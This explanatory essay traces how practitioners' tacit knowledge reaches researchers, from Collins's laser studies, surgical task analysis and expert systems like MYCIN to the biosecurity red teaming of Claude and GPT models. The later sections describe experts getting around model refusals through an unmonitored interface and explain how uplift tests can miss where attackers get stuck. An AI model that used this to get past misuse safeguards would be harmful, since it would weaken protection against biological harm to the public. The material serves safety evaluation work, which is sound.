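# Practitioners' tacit knowledge in AI safety: what researchers lack and how it has been transferred

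## Tacit knowledge, deployment and how know-how is passed on

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use in their work but have not put into words, or cannot. For example, a nurse who has spent a year on one hospital ward knows which alarms her colleagues rush to answer and which ones ring until somebody walks past and silences them, including one or two that ought to matter. The monitor's manual lists the threshold at which each alarm sounds, but nobody has written down how the night shift responds.

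Deployment knowledge is knowledge of how a system behaves once people use, misuse, ignore or attack it in real conditions. AI safety, the field that tries to foresee and prevent harm from AI systems, depends on this knowledge, but its researchers can seldom gather it themselves. A team at an AI company can measure how a model answers ten thousand test questions, but clinicians know better whether someone at the end of a shift will read the answer, and investigators know better what a criminal would bother to ask. AI companies and safety organisations have therefore turned to people who run clinics, hunt for software flaws, investigate accidents or study weapons programmes. Sociologists and psychologists had studied how to draw out know-how and pass it on to others for decades before AI companies faced the problem.

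### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and later summarised it by saying that we can know more than we can tell. Most people, for example, recognise a friend's face at once but could not explain how they do it. Polanyi wrote mainly about individuals, while Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, was more interested in how knowledge passes between people. Collins came to think that Polanyi's term covered three different things.

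Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, describes relational tacit knowledge as "tacit for no deep reason". Someone keeps it secret, or leaves it out because they do not realise the other person needs to hear it, which he calls "mismatched saliences". Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the trained body. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people learn it only by living among its members. Riding a bicycle takes both somatic and collective knowledge, according to Chicago Reference's summary of Collins's book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. Balance is somatic, while getting through traffic is collective because it depends on what other road users in that place expect.

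Collins holds that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, given enough effort or science. He sees no way to do the same for collective knowledge with what anyone understands now. In his example of the master baker, a machine can take over much of the work, but people who share the standard still have to judge how far short of it a loaf can fall and be acceptable.

Learners cannot easily tell which kind of tacit knowledge they lack, because the kinds usually occur together and each leaves them unable to make something work without a practitioner's help. Yet the remedies take very different amounts of effort. One good question may bring out relational knowledge, while collective knowledge requires either a long stay among practitioners or a practitioner on the team.

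### Copying a laser

Collins formed these ideas while watching physicists fail to copy a laser. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. Other laboratories had been trying to achieve this and failing. The device was fairly small and inexpensive, with equipment that cost between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

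In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and interviewed their members at length. Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was by then considerable. The laboratories that succeeded had learned by visiting or telephoning a laboratory with a working laser, or by exchanging staff with it. He counted twelve links through which know-how had passed between laboratories, four of which involved someone working at the other laboratory for a while. One visit was often not enough, and visitors telephoned again after the lasers they built at home failed.

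In two of his respondents' stories, a laboratory tried and failed to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. Every laboratory that passed on the skill had a working laser of its own.

In a later interview, Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gave an example of what the go-betweens and the papers lacked. A circuit diagram shows a capacitor joined to the laser's top electrode. A builder with only the diagram naturally puts the capacitor, which is big and heavy, on the bench. The lead up to the electrode is then too long, so its inductance (its resistance to rapid changes in current) is too high and the laser does not fire. A builder who has been inside another laboratory makes a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. The diagram leaves this out because circuit diagrams don't show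 distances, not because anyone was hiding it.

Sometimes the people passing on the know-how did not know which details mattered either. One of them supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact, which one British laboratory found impossible to achieve. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory had built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that a conversation between the British groups would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

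The universities saw one another as rivals, so that conversation did not take place. They rarely refused a visit, but they answered only what the visitor asked. One scientist told Collins that he had given "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The laboratory that helped everyone was a government defence establishment, so far ahead that it had nothing to fear from the others. AI researchers who consult a security firm or a hospital can likewise expect to hear less when the other side has more to lose.

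Collins's study was small, covering seven laboratories and one device, and he says the field probably suited his argument unusually well because it was new and experimental. He also doesn't claim that print can never be enough. One later article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American team set out to follow it, though they began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. In a second case, Western laboratories took some twenty years to repeat Russian physicists' measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes the delay at least partly to missing tacit knowledge.

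Collins later judged that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational tacit knowledge. This is encouraging, because such knowledge can be written down once someone realises it matters, as the position of the capacitor could have been. Contact with a working group let the learners see things nobody had thought to mention and gave them somebody to ask when the first attempt failed. A good list of questions can replace some of that contact, but not all of it, because a person who has never seen the machine does not know what to ask.

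### Talking about a practice without doing it

Few AI researchers will ever culture a virus or run a hospital ward, so it matters how much they can learn by talking to people who do. Collins and his Cardiff colleague Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work itself, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about the work as practitioners do without being able to do it. In *Expertise revisited I* (2016), they argue that people can acquire a real understanding of a practice from spoken language alone if they spend long enough talking with its practitioners. They say that managers of technical projects and reviewers of other scientists' grant applications rely on this kind of understanding.

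An argument between Collins and Barry Barish, the leader of LIGO, shows how high the standard is. Collins had spent years among the physicists of LIGO, the American project to detect gravitational waves. Some of them wanted more research on noise in a 40-metre prototype before anyone built the 4-kilometre machines. Barish said that the prototype was already quiet enough and that extra length would supply the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with power recycling, a way of increasing the light in the instrument that the big machines would need. It had not. When Collins asked whether the new configuration could therefore bring in noise that the prototype had never shown, Barish said "Of course," although he regarded such noise as hard, boring work and no fundamental obstacle. Collins could not have built any part of either machine, but he knew enough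 to find an unresolved question in the argument.

Collins and Evans measure this ability with the imitation game, a relative of the Turing test. A judge who belongs to the group questions two hidden people, one a genuine member and the other a pretender, and tries to tell which is which. Colour-blind people have spent their lives among others who talk about colour, and judges could not tell them from people with normal sight, according to Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008). In a later variant, *The Modified Imitation Game*, blind and sighted people described what goes through their minds when they cross a street, once truthfully and once posing as the other group. The results supported the view that people can pick up interactional expertise by immersion in the group that has it.

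Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist after almost a decade of fieldwork, but the organisers had helped him by banning mathematical questions, leaving out personal ones and editing the answers to remove signs of style. Collins and Evans therefore do not require outsiders to pass a real imitation game. They suggest that outsiders ask themselves which questions they would fail and whether those failures affect the claims they want to make.

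Fluency lets an outsider ask sharp questions and notice weak answers, but even a fluent outsider may be unable to teach someone else to build a device. This doesn't contradict the finding that go-betweens who had the particulars of the laser could not pass them on, especially since knowing the particulars is much less than being fluent. Collins and Evans apply the idea of fluency to the sheep farmers whom the sociologist Brian Wynne studied after fallout from Chernobyl reached the hills of northern England. The farmers had the contributory expertise, and the scientists who came to advise them needed interactional expertise in sheep farming to understand what the farmers knew.

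### Work as imagined and work as done

An outsider who wants to learn how an organisation works usually starts with its managers and written procedures, but their account may not match how the work is done. The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel popularised the distinction between work as imagined, which is what managers, designers and regulators believe happens, and work as done, which is what people do in practice, for example when two colleagues are off sick, the right part is out of stock and patients are waiting.

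Hollnagel treats the gap as adjustment rather than disobedience. People adjust because no procedure can cover every condition, and their adjustments are why work mostly goes well and also why it sometimes goes wrong. The nurse who silences an alarm without looking breaks a rule, but if she answered every alarm on a ward where they ring all day, she would have little time left for patients. Safety researchers use the term "alert fatigue" for this habit of ignoring warnings because there are too many of them.

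A researcher who builds a test from the procedure manual will therefore test an AI system for a workplace that differs somewhat from the real one. Interviews only partly solve this, because staff may protect themselves by giving an outsider the official version. To learn how the work is actually done, somebody has to watch it or ask a worker who has no reason to hold back.

### What surgeons leave out

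Even practitioners who want to explain everything leave out most of their decisions. The best measurements of this come from surgery, where Richard Clark, Maura Sullivan and others at the University of Southern California compared what surgeons say with what they do. They used cognitive task analysis, a form of knowledge elicitation (getting experts to state what they know, by interview, observation or test). The interviewer takes the expert through a task step by step and asks what they had to decide at each point and what conditions would have changed their decision.

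Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons as each taught junior doctors to perform a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. All three were reputed to be outstanding teachers, and the researchers had told them to think aloud and be thorough. The team then interviewed them, drew up a checklist of 26 steps and a list of decision points, such as how much one can push without causing harm, and checked the films against both. The best of the three mentioned 61 per cent of the steps, explained how to do 50 per cent, and named 43 per cent of the decisions. The other two explained how to do 30 and 26 per cent of the steps and named 25 and 38 per cent of the decisions.

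The standard list used for scoring in that study came from interviews with the same three surgeons, and a single analyst did the scoring. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) improved on this by including three further surgeons when drawing up the list. The procedure was a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening into the airway through the front of the neck. The three surgeons on film left out an average of 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions, and they explained how to perform an action only 13 per cent of the time. When a trained interviewer asked them to recall the procedure unaided, they gave 44 per cent of the steps. With prompting, they gave 66 per cent.

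In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons the same question about inserting a shunt, a tube that carries blood past an injured artery in the thigh. Surgeons who described the procedure without the interview left out nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decisions. The full interview produced an account about 70 per cent more complete and accurate, but only one surgeon received it, so that comparison is weak. Having instruments to hand also helped the other surgeons remember steps.

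The researchers' explanation is that practice makes a skill automatic. After enough operations, surgeons no longer notice that they are making decisions, so they cannot report them. Builders of expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's reasoning from written rules, had run into the same problem years earlier.

Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) tested whether restoring the missing steps improves training. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, they randomly assigned 26 students and junior surgeons to ordinary teaching of the airway procedure or to teaching that drew on the interviews. Trainees whose teaching drew on the interviews averaged 17.75 out of 19 when they performed the procedure on a model of the neck, against 15.14 for the others, though their teacher had been one of the surgeons interviewed, which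 may account for some of the difference. The two groups did not differ significantly on a written test of the same procedure. This is relevant to the design of tests for AI systems, because the written test did not detect the gain from elicited know-how that appeared in practice.

These studies are small, come from one overlapping group of researchers, and cover physical procedures with a fairly fixed order, so the 70 per cent figure may not apply to virologists or penetration testers. But the mechanism is general enough that a safety team that asks a specialist for "the main risks" in an hour's call has probably heard the steps and missed many of the decisions. Learning more of those decisions takes longer. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours analysing a single procedure.

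### When intuition deserves trust

In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined how far to rely on an expert's firm judgement, such as one given in an interview. Although Kahneman was known for showing how badly confident people judge and Klein for studying fire commanders who judged well in seconds, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the cues people see to predict what follows, and the expert must have had long practice in it with good feedback. They also concluded that an expert's own confidence is a poor guide to whether the judgement is reliable.

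A surgeon meets both conditions for most of an operation, because anatomy varies within limits and a wrong cut bleeds at once. A forecaster of rare attacks meets neither. There are few past cases, and attackers change their methods when defenders learn them. An analyst who has warned for ten years of an attack that has not come also cannot know whether the warning was mistaken, whether it prevented the attack, or whether the attack is still coming.

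The same expert can answer one question from experience and another by guessing. A biologist who has trained forty students knows from watching them which steps beginners get wrong, but can only guess how likely a terrorist group is to try those steps, and may sound equally confident about both. A security specialist who sees ordinary break-ins every week may never see an attack on a power grid. People who consult these experts have to judge separately whether each answer rests on experience, because credentials don't show this.

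### The terms of AI safety testing

Practitioners' knowledge enters AI safety work through a few standard tools. A threat model describes who might cause harm, by what route, with what means, and where they would get stuck. Outsiders usually find it hardest to say where someone would get stuck. An evaluation is a repeatable test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. To grade longer answers, evaluators often use a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points, written by experts. Capability elicitation means getting the model to show the most it can do in such a test, and is different from eliciting knowledge from people.

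In red teaming, people deliberately look for harmful or failing behaviour in a system before others find it. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other sources such as the internet. Researchers usually measure it by giving the model to one group and not to another. Results of these kinds can go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

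AI developers' threat models still lack detail that practitioners could supply. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve AI developers. The policy of the start-up Magic describes a malicious person with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to spend and a million dollars' worth of computing. Others say only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and the policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker at all. Without knowing how much time and money the attacker has, an evaluator cannot decide whether a model should get five attempts at a task or a hundred.

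In its brief *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises evaluators to consult subject specialists throughout the evaluation process. It also advises them to test ordinary use as well as attacks, because users can cause harm without meaning to.

### What researchers tend to lack

Much of what the specialists could add concerns people more than the model. A tester reads an answer looking for flaws, while a doctor with patients waiting takes the first line that looks usable. If the system has been right all week, she also checks less each day, a decline researchers call automation complacency. Testers can imitate haste, but they first have to know which checks people drop when hurried, and that differs between workplaces.

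Adversaries also have limited time. They choose methods by cost, the risk of getting caught and what they already know how to do, so a method that alarms researchers in a laboratory may not interest a criminal who has an easier one. Investigators know these preferences for common crimes, but they have only a handful of cases of the rarest attacks, and Kahneman and Klein would consider judgments based on so few cases uncertain.

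A warning's effect depends on how many others the user has already dismissed that day, so a clinic has to settle its alert thresholds in use rather than at the design stage. Incident reporting also depends on working conditions, because people record only what they have time to write up and are not afraid to admit. A near miss that hurt no one may go unrecorded. Staff could often say which kinds of event are never reported, and they also know who acts on the reports. A nurse with a faulty alarm can write to the ward manager, the hospital's engineers or the manufacturer, and she knows from experience which of them will respond.

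## Expert systems: the first attempt to write down what practitioners know

In the 1960s, AI researchers began collecting specialists' knowledge to build into expert systems. They interviewed a doctor, chemist or engineer, turned the answers into if-then rules, ran the program on real cases and took its mistakes back to the specialist. A group at Stanford University began an early example, DENDRAL, in 1965 to work out the structure of molecules from chemists' measurements. By the 1980s researchers had also applied the method to medicine, electronics and tax advice. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* credits Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's creators, with the term "knowledge engineering" for this work. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), Feigenbaum listed acquiring experts' knowledge as one of the main technical problems of the work, along with representing it and using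 it to reason.

### MYCIN's rules

A group of doctors and computer scientists at Stanford began work on MYCIN in 1972. The program advised on antibiotics for serious blood infections and, later, for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Doctors often have to treat these infections before the laboratory has identified the organism. MYCIN chose among 120 organisms and eventually had about 450 rules, according to its builders' review of the project, *Major Lessons from This Work*.

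Under one typical rule, if an organism is gram-positive (it holds a dye that laboratories use to sort bacteria), is round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7, that it is a streptococcus. The program worked backwards from such conclusions. To decide whether a patient had a streptococcus, it looked up every rule that could establish this, then prompted the doctor for information about each rule's conditions or tried to establish them from other rules.

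The builders also had to write rules that no doctor would have thought to mention, such as the rule that a male patient is not pregnant. Without it, the program could pursue pointless lines of inquiry before it reached a condition about pregnancy. The builders did not foresee every such gap. The computer scientist John McCarthy once entered into MYCIN that a male patient's sample came from amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, and the program accepted the answer.

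A rule's strength is called its certainty factor. The builders asked experts how much more strongly they would believe the conclusion once they knew the conditions held. If two rules support the same conclusion with factors *x* and *y*, the combined factor is *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), so the second rule removes a fraction *y* of the doubt left by the first. For example, if one rule supports streptococcus at 0.7 and another at 0.4, the combined factor is 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82. Two weak rules at 0.1 each give 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19, just below MYCIN's threshold of 0.2 for further consideration of an organism.

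The builders had picked a threshold of 0.2 to spare doctors unnecessary questions, and experts sometimes set their factors with it in mind. The factors also mixed how likely an infection was with how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated. The builders would have liked to separate the two, but this required more precision than the specialists "were willing or able to supply". The formula treated each rule as independent evidence, so when two signs had the same cause, a physician reviewing the rules had to notice and lower the numbers.

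### The test against physicians

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with physicians on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's meningitis rules chose the cases from hospital records to include bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infections. Five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each read a written summary of every case and recommended treatment. The researchers ran MYCIN on the same summaries and included the treatment each patient had actually received in the comparison. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all the recommendations without knowing who had made them or that a computer program was involved.

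| Source of the recommendation | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable infection (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
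| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, on only ten cases, so the safest reading is that its advice was about as good as the specialists'. The judges also disagreed. In one case, four judges recommended penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, but the other four wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN's advice unacceptable.

Everyone in the test worked from a written summary, so somebody had already examined the patient and decided which findings to record. The test measured the quality of the advice, and Yu and colleagues left open whether practising doctors would accept it.

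### Why doctors did not use it

The team planned to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped work on the medical rules in 1978, before the evaluation was published. Funding was one difficulty. Medical agencies wanted a finished product, and after three years only the AI side of the project still had support.

MYCIN was also a nuisance to use. Doctors had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions per consultation, and the number rose as the builders added rules. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* (1978) explains which keys delete a character, a word and a whole line. A doctor who knew the decisive fact could not enter it until the program asked for it. Some of the answers were already on other computers in the same building, but the team had not connected MYCIN to them. A doctor could telephone a specialist in less time. Most hospitals also lacked a computer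 that could run MYCIN.

Doctors are also legally responsible for what they prescribe, so they wanted to understand the reasons for a recommendation, but MYCIN could only show them the rules it had applied. The builders worked in a teaching hospital, where physicians needed less help with antibiotics or did not want it. They ended up designing for doctors outside the universities, whom they did not see day to day. They had assumed that doctors would adopt a program that performed well on a problem doctors often got wrong, an assumption they later called naive.

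They applied some of these lessons to ONCOCIN, a system for cancer treatment. Doctors used a special keypad to enter data in an on-screen flow sheet. In an experimental version, the doctor stated a plan first, and the program objected only if the plan was significantly worse than its own.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Feigenbaum argued that the slowest part of building an expert system was getting the knowledge out of the expert and into the program, a problem that became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. MYCIN's builders reached the same view, though some of their funders seemed to believe that copying textbook sentences into rules would produce clinical expertise. The experts' first rules were usually too general, and the experts corrected them much better when they saw the program go wrong on a particular patient than when they considered them in the abstract.

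Two experts might also use different concepts to divide up the subject. The team had no method for reconciling these concepts, so it put one person in charge of keeping the rules consistent. It also tried to do without the interviewer by building tools that let doctors enter rules themselves. Such tools may suit simple subjects, but the builders noticed that experts in more complex fields had less time to spare.

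Even a rule that worked could leave out most of what its author knew. The MYCIN team built a tutoring program on its rules, assuming that rules good enough to treat patients would be good enough to teach students, and found that they were not. A specialist's rule often omits the steps between a sign and a conclusion. For example, MYCIN's rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children does not include the reason, which is that the drug discolours growing teeth. Without knowing that reason, a student cannot judge when to make an exception.

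### Forsythe among the knowledge engineers

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe doubted that the trouble lay mainly with the experts. Beginning in the 1980s, she observed and interviewed knowledge engineers in several academic laboratories. *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a student essay by Roy for a course at MIT, summarises her findings. The engineers thought it obvious that knowledge was something experts had and novices lacked, that it was in the expert's head, and that it took the form of rules that would hold anywhere. They therefore relied on interviews, usually with a single expert whom they took to represent the whole field, and seldom watched that person work. The interviews collected what the expert was conscious of knowing, so the programs left out common sense, local custom and knowledge spread among colleagues.

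Forsythe saw a similar habit in how the engineers described their own jobs. They counted solving problems and writing programs as real work, and tended to leave out the meetings, messages and administration that took up much of the week. She connected this with what they left out when they interviewed other people. When an expert system failed abruptly on a case just outside its rules, the engineers called it the "knowledge cliff". They regarded the cliff as a technical problem, but Forsythe thought their assumptions about what was worth recording also helped explain it.

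Many of these systems did well in tests, but the people who were supposed to use them resisted them. Developers often blamed the users, saying they were afraid of computers or unwilling to change. Forsythe replied that the developers had seldom studied the users' work or asked what problem the users wanted solved. MYCIN's builders criticize themselves for much the same failing.

Fieldwork alone did not solve the problem. Forsythe later joined a project to build a system that would explain migraine to patients. The team observed consultations and interviewed patients and doctors, but she concluded that the finished design still mostly reflected the doctors' view of what patients ought to know.

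The engineers had a case too. Roy objects that Forsythe studied a narrow group, and that other AI researchers had already argued that every way of representing knowledge leaves something out. Someone who has to deliver a program made of rules will naturally look for knowledge that fits into rules. Not all the engineers ignored her. Bruce Buchanan, one of the leaders of the MYCIN project, wrote with her about the mistakes they had seen in interviews with experts. *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems* (Forsythe and Buchanan, 1989) traces some of these to poor interviewing technique and others to the engineers' conceptual approach.

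### A system that worked, and better ways of asking

Some expert systems did go into daily use. The best known is XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital sold its VAX computers as collections of parts, and an order could easily lack a cable or include components that did not fit together. From 1980 XCON checked orders, added missing parts and laid out how to assemble the machine. By the late 1980s it had more than 6,000 rules, and Digital estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year.

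XCON had several advantages over MYCIN. Much of the knowledge it needed was already in Digital's engineering documents, and its builders could repeatedly consult the employees who had the rest. Technicians discovered mistakes when they tried to assemble a machine. Digital also controlled the work that the program had to fit into. Even so, the program's knowledge kept going out of date because new products appeared constantly, and Digital's staff had to change roughly half the rules each year.

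Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, reviewed several actual projects to correct the inflated expectations of the time and advise on choosing suitable applications. MYCIN's builders similarly recommended problems that have a limited vocabulary and a fixed list of possible answers, and that practitioners already take to textbooks or colleagues.

Researchers also improved their methods for drawing knowledge out of experts. *Eliciting knowledge from experts* sorts these methods into three groups: analysis of the tasks experts normally perform, interviews, and contrived tasks that reveal how experts reason without necessarily asking them about it. In a contrived task, an expert might sort cases into groups or work through a problem with some of the usual information missing. Cognitive task analysis, the step-by-step interview that recovered some of the surgeons' missing decisions,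 is part of the same effort. But these methods take even more of the expert's time.

### Letting a language model find the rules

A language model offers a way to extract experts' knowledge without interviewing them. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 written conversations in which a child makes an arithmetic mistake, each with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an experienced teacher would have given. They asked the model to extract the teachers' thinking process, and it produced eight-step guidance. They compared this with three-step guidance that earlier researchers had written after interviewing four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis.

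In the first experiment, GPT-4o used each set of guidance to reply to new mistakes, then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for being useful, caring and human-sounding. Replies based on the conversations scored 0.25 points higher on average than those based on the interviews, and 0.68 higher than the teachers' own replies. In the second experiment, 456 people who had never tutored mathematics wrote the replies. Those without guidance scored 0.84 points below the teachers, and those with the interview guidance scored 0.43 below. Those with the conversation guidance scored about the same as the teachers.

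This advantage over the interviews was almost entirely in tone. The novices' replies were more caring but not significantly more useful. The model's second step was to acknowledge the student's effort first, while the interview guidance listed encouragement as one option among many. About 60 per cent of the replies written with the model opened with a phrase such as "Good try".

The format of the guidance may also explain part of the result. The interviews produced a list of categories to choose from, while the model wrote instructions that a beginner could follow directly. When Cho and colleagues required the model to use three steps too, its guidance no longer did significantly better than the interview guidance in either experiment. The model also already contained a good deal of information about teaching, since the guidance it wrote without seeing any conversations did about as well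 as the teachers'.

The researchers then tried advice unrelated to mathematics. Two colleges' general tips on correcting students in any subject scored about as well overall as the guidance from the 320 conversations, and one set scored higher for caring. But the two sets scored 0.40 and 0.60 points lower for usefulness, and tips for writing tutors did worse overall. When the model could search all 420 available conversations, its guidance also beat the general tips overall. The conversations therefore contained something specific to teaching arithmetic, but a single average score could obscure it because a friendly tone could make up for less useful advice. AI developers face the same difficulty when they grade medical answers, which is one reason they have asked physicians to write detailed rubrics.

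The experiments show that a model can quickly turn a record of experts at work into usable guidance without taking more of the experts' time. No child received the replies, so the experiments do not show whether children would learn more from them. Eight people with tutoring experience checked a sample of the model's scores and agreed with those scores less closely on usefulness than on caring.

Text tutoring also suits the method unusually well, because everything the tutor tells the child is in the record. Hospital records seldom show which alarms a nurse ignored or why, so a team using the method on a ward would first have to send someone to watch the nurses.

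## Biosecurity specialists and the first threat models for language models

Builders of expert systems had interviewed specialists to put their knowledge into programs, but by 2023 AI developers needed specialists to find out what dangerous knowledge their models already contained. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted to know whether a language model could help someone make a biological weapon. Judging a model's answers requires a specialist, because an answer that sounds alarming may be wrong, useless in practice or available in any university library. Anthropic approached Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, which staffed the project with people who had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity.

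### Questions about the whole pathway

Gryphon's specialists wrote several dozen questions about the critical knowledge an attacker would lack, from choosing a weapon to using it. The fullest public account of the method is the *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum on AI risk. The questions went beyond laboratory science. According to Casagrande, the models could also help an experienced scientist with parts of the task that scientists aren't formally trained in, which a test confined to biology would have missed.

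AI researchers did not know what to ask, much like the physicists who had only a laser's circuit diagram. Gryphon's know-how reached Anthropic mainly as a list of questions and as judgments of the answers. One member of the team, a former postdoctoral fellow in a laboratory that studied a virus capable of causing a pandemic, found that the models could solve common problems in working with that virus at the level of a postdoctoral researcher. Kahneman and Klein would probably trust this judgment, because it came from someone who had worked on those problems and seen which remedies succeeded.

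A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so the team asked every question at least ten times. The models got almost every question right at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always. Being right at least sometimes is a low bar, because a model that is right only one time in five has an 89 per cent chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. A beginner, unlike a specialist, may not be able to pick the good answer out of the ten.

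Gryphon and the developers also tested versions of the models that simulated what had been available several months or a year earlier. These versions did significantly worse on a test of more than a dozen questions asked 10,000 times. Casagrande concluded that his team would probably have called the risk low a year earlier. Extrapolating from the measured improvement, he also concluded that models able to give real help might be available within a year.

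### Harm as a chain of accurate answers

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reports that biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours red teaming over six months. They used a private interface without the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public products, and they had to learn how to talk to the model and get around its refusals. The experts and Anthropic's staff began with the threat model: which information is dangerous, how someone would combine it, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be.

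The specialists concluded that causing harm often takes many accurate pieces of information, so a single harmful-sounding answer is a poor measure of danger. Suppose a plan depends on ten facts and the person asking cannot spot a wrong one. A model that gets each fact right 90 per cent of the time will supply all ten correctly about 35 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, it will do so about 90 per cent of the time. The true figures would differ, because real users can check facts elsewhere and a model's mistakes are seldom independent, but the example shows why the specialists cared how often a model was right.

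Scoring a whole chain can also hide where people get stuck, which a threat model needs to record. OpenAI ran a study in which people tried to identify the steps of a plan with or without GPT-4. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones. Someone who missed only one early step could therefore score about the same as someone who knew nothing.

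Anthropic changed its training so that the model could better distinguish harmful from harmless uses of biology. It also added filters that make it harder to obtain the series of expert-level answers in the threat model. The company says the training changes meaningfully reduced harmful outputs, but it published no figures.

Anthropic then asked Gryphon which kinds of misuse its models should be trained not to assist. Gryphon held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts, who discussed dangerous scenarios and the gaps in knowledge that currently prevent them. The resulting list went well beyond weapons and included damage to ecosystems and the biotechnology economy, access to laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, and the recovery of details removed from sensitive papers. The experts could describe the gaps from experience, but probably few of them had seen such an attack, so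 their choice of scenarios involved more guesswork.

### The Senate testimony

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented the findings to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. The *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) states that some steps in using biology to cause harm involve knowledge "that cannot be found on Google or in textbooks". The Washington Times (2023) reported that at the hearing he called this "one of the things that currently keeps us safe from attacks". He did not use the term tacit knowledge, but his argument depends on the idea. Models could then fill in some of the missing steps, incompletely and unreliably, but he saw a substantial risk that within two to three years they would fill in all of them unless developers added safeguards.

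Relational tacit knowledge may explain how a program trained on text could supply knowledge that is not in textbooks. Someone may have mentioned a useful detail once, in a thesis or a discussion among specialists, where a newcomer would not know to look for it. A model could have learned the detail there or inferred it from related cases. This explanation works much less well for manual skills learned through practice.

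The two to three years in Amodei's forecast have now passed. In a small 2025 study, Anthropic found that its latest model gave novices some uplift, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail, and the experts who probed the model reached mixed conclusions. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating three new models as "High" capability in biological and chemical risk, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI uses that level for models that could give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Amodei's timing roughly matches when developers began to treat the risk as serious, though the classification does not show that a model can fill in every missing piece.

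### Turning experience into test questions

Specialists cannot spend 150 hours on every new model, so developers wanted tests they could run automatically. OpenAI also worked with Gryphon, which it chose for its experience with dangerous biological agents in a national security setting. Together they wrote long-form questions, with detailed rubrics, on five stages of creating a biological threat. Another AI model grades the answers. A biosecurity expert checked its grading, and OpenAI adjusted the rubrics and the grader in response.

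They also built a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. In the report on its gpt-oss models, OpenAI (2025) says a tacit knowledge question should be obscure to anyone outside the field, so that finding the answer means tracking down a paper's author or knowing people who do the work. The answer to a troubleshooting question should be known only to people who have tried the procedure. OpenAI has not published the questions, partly because a model that had seen them in training could repeat the answers.

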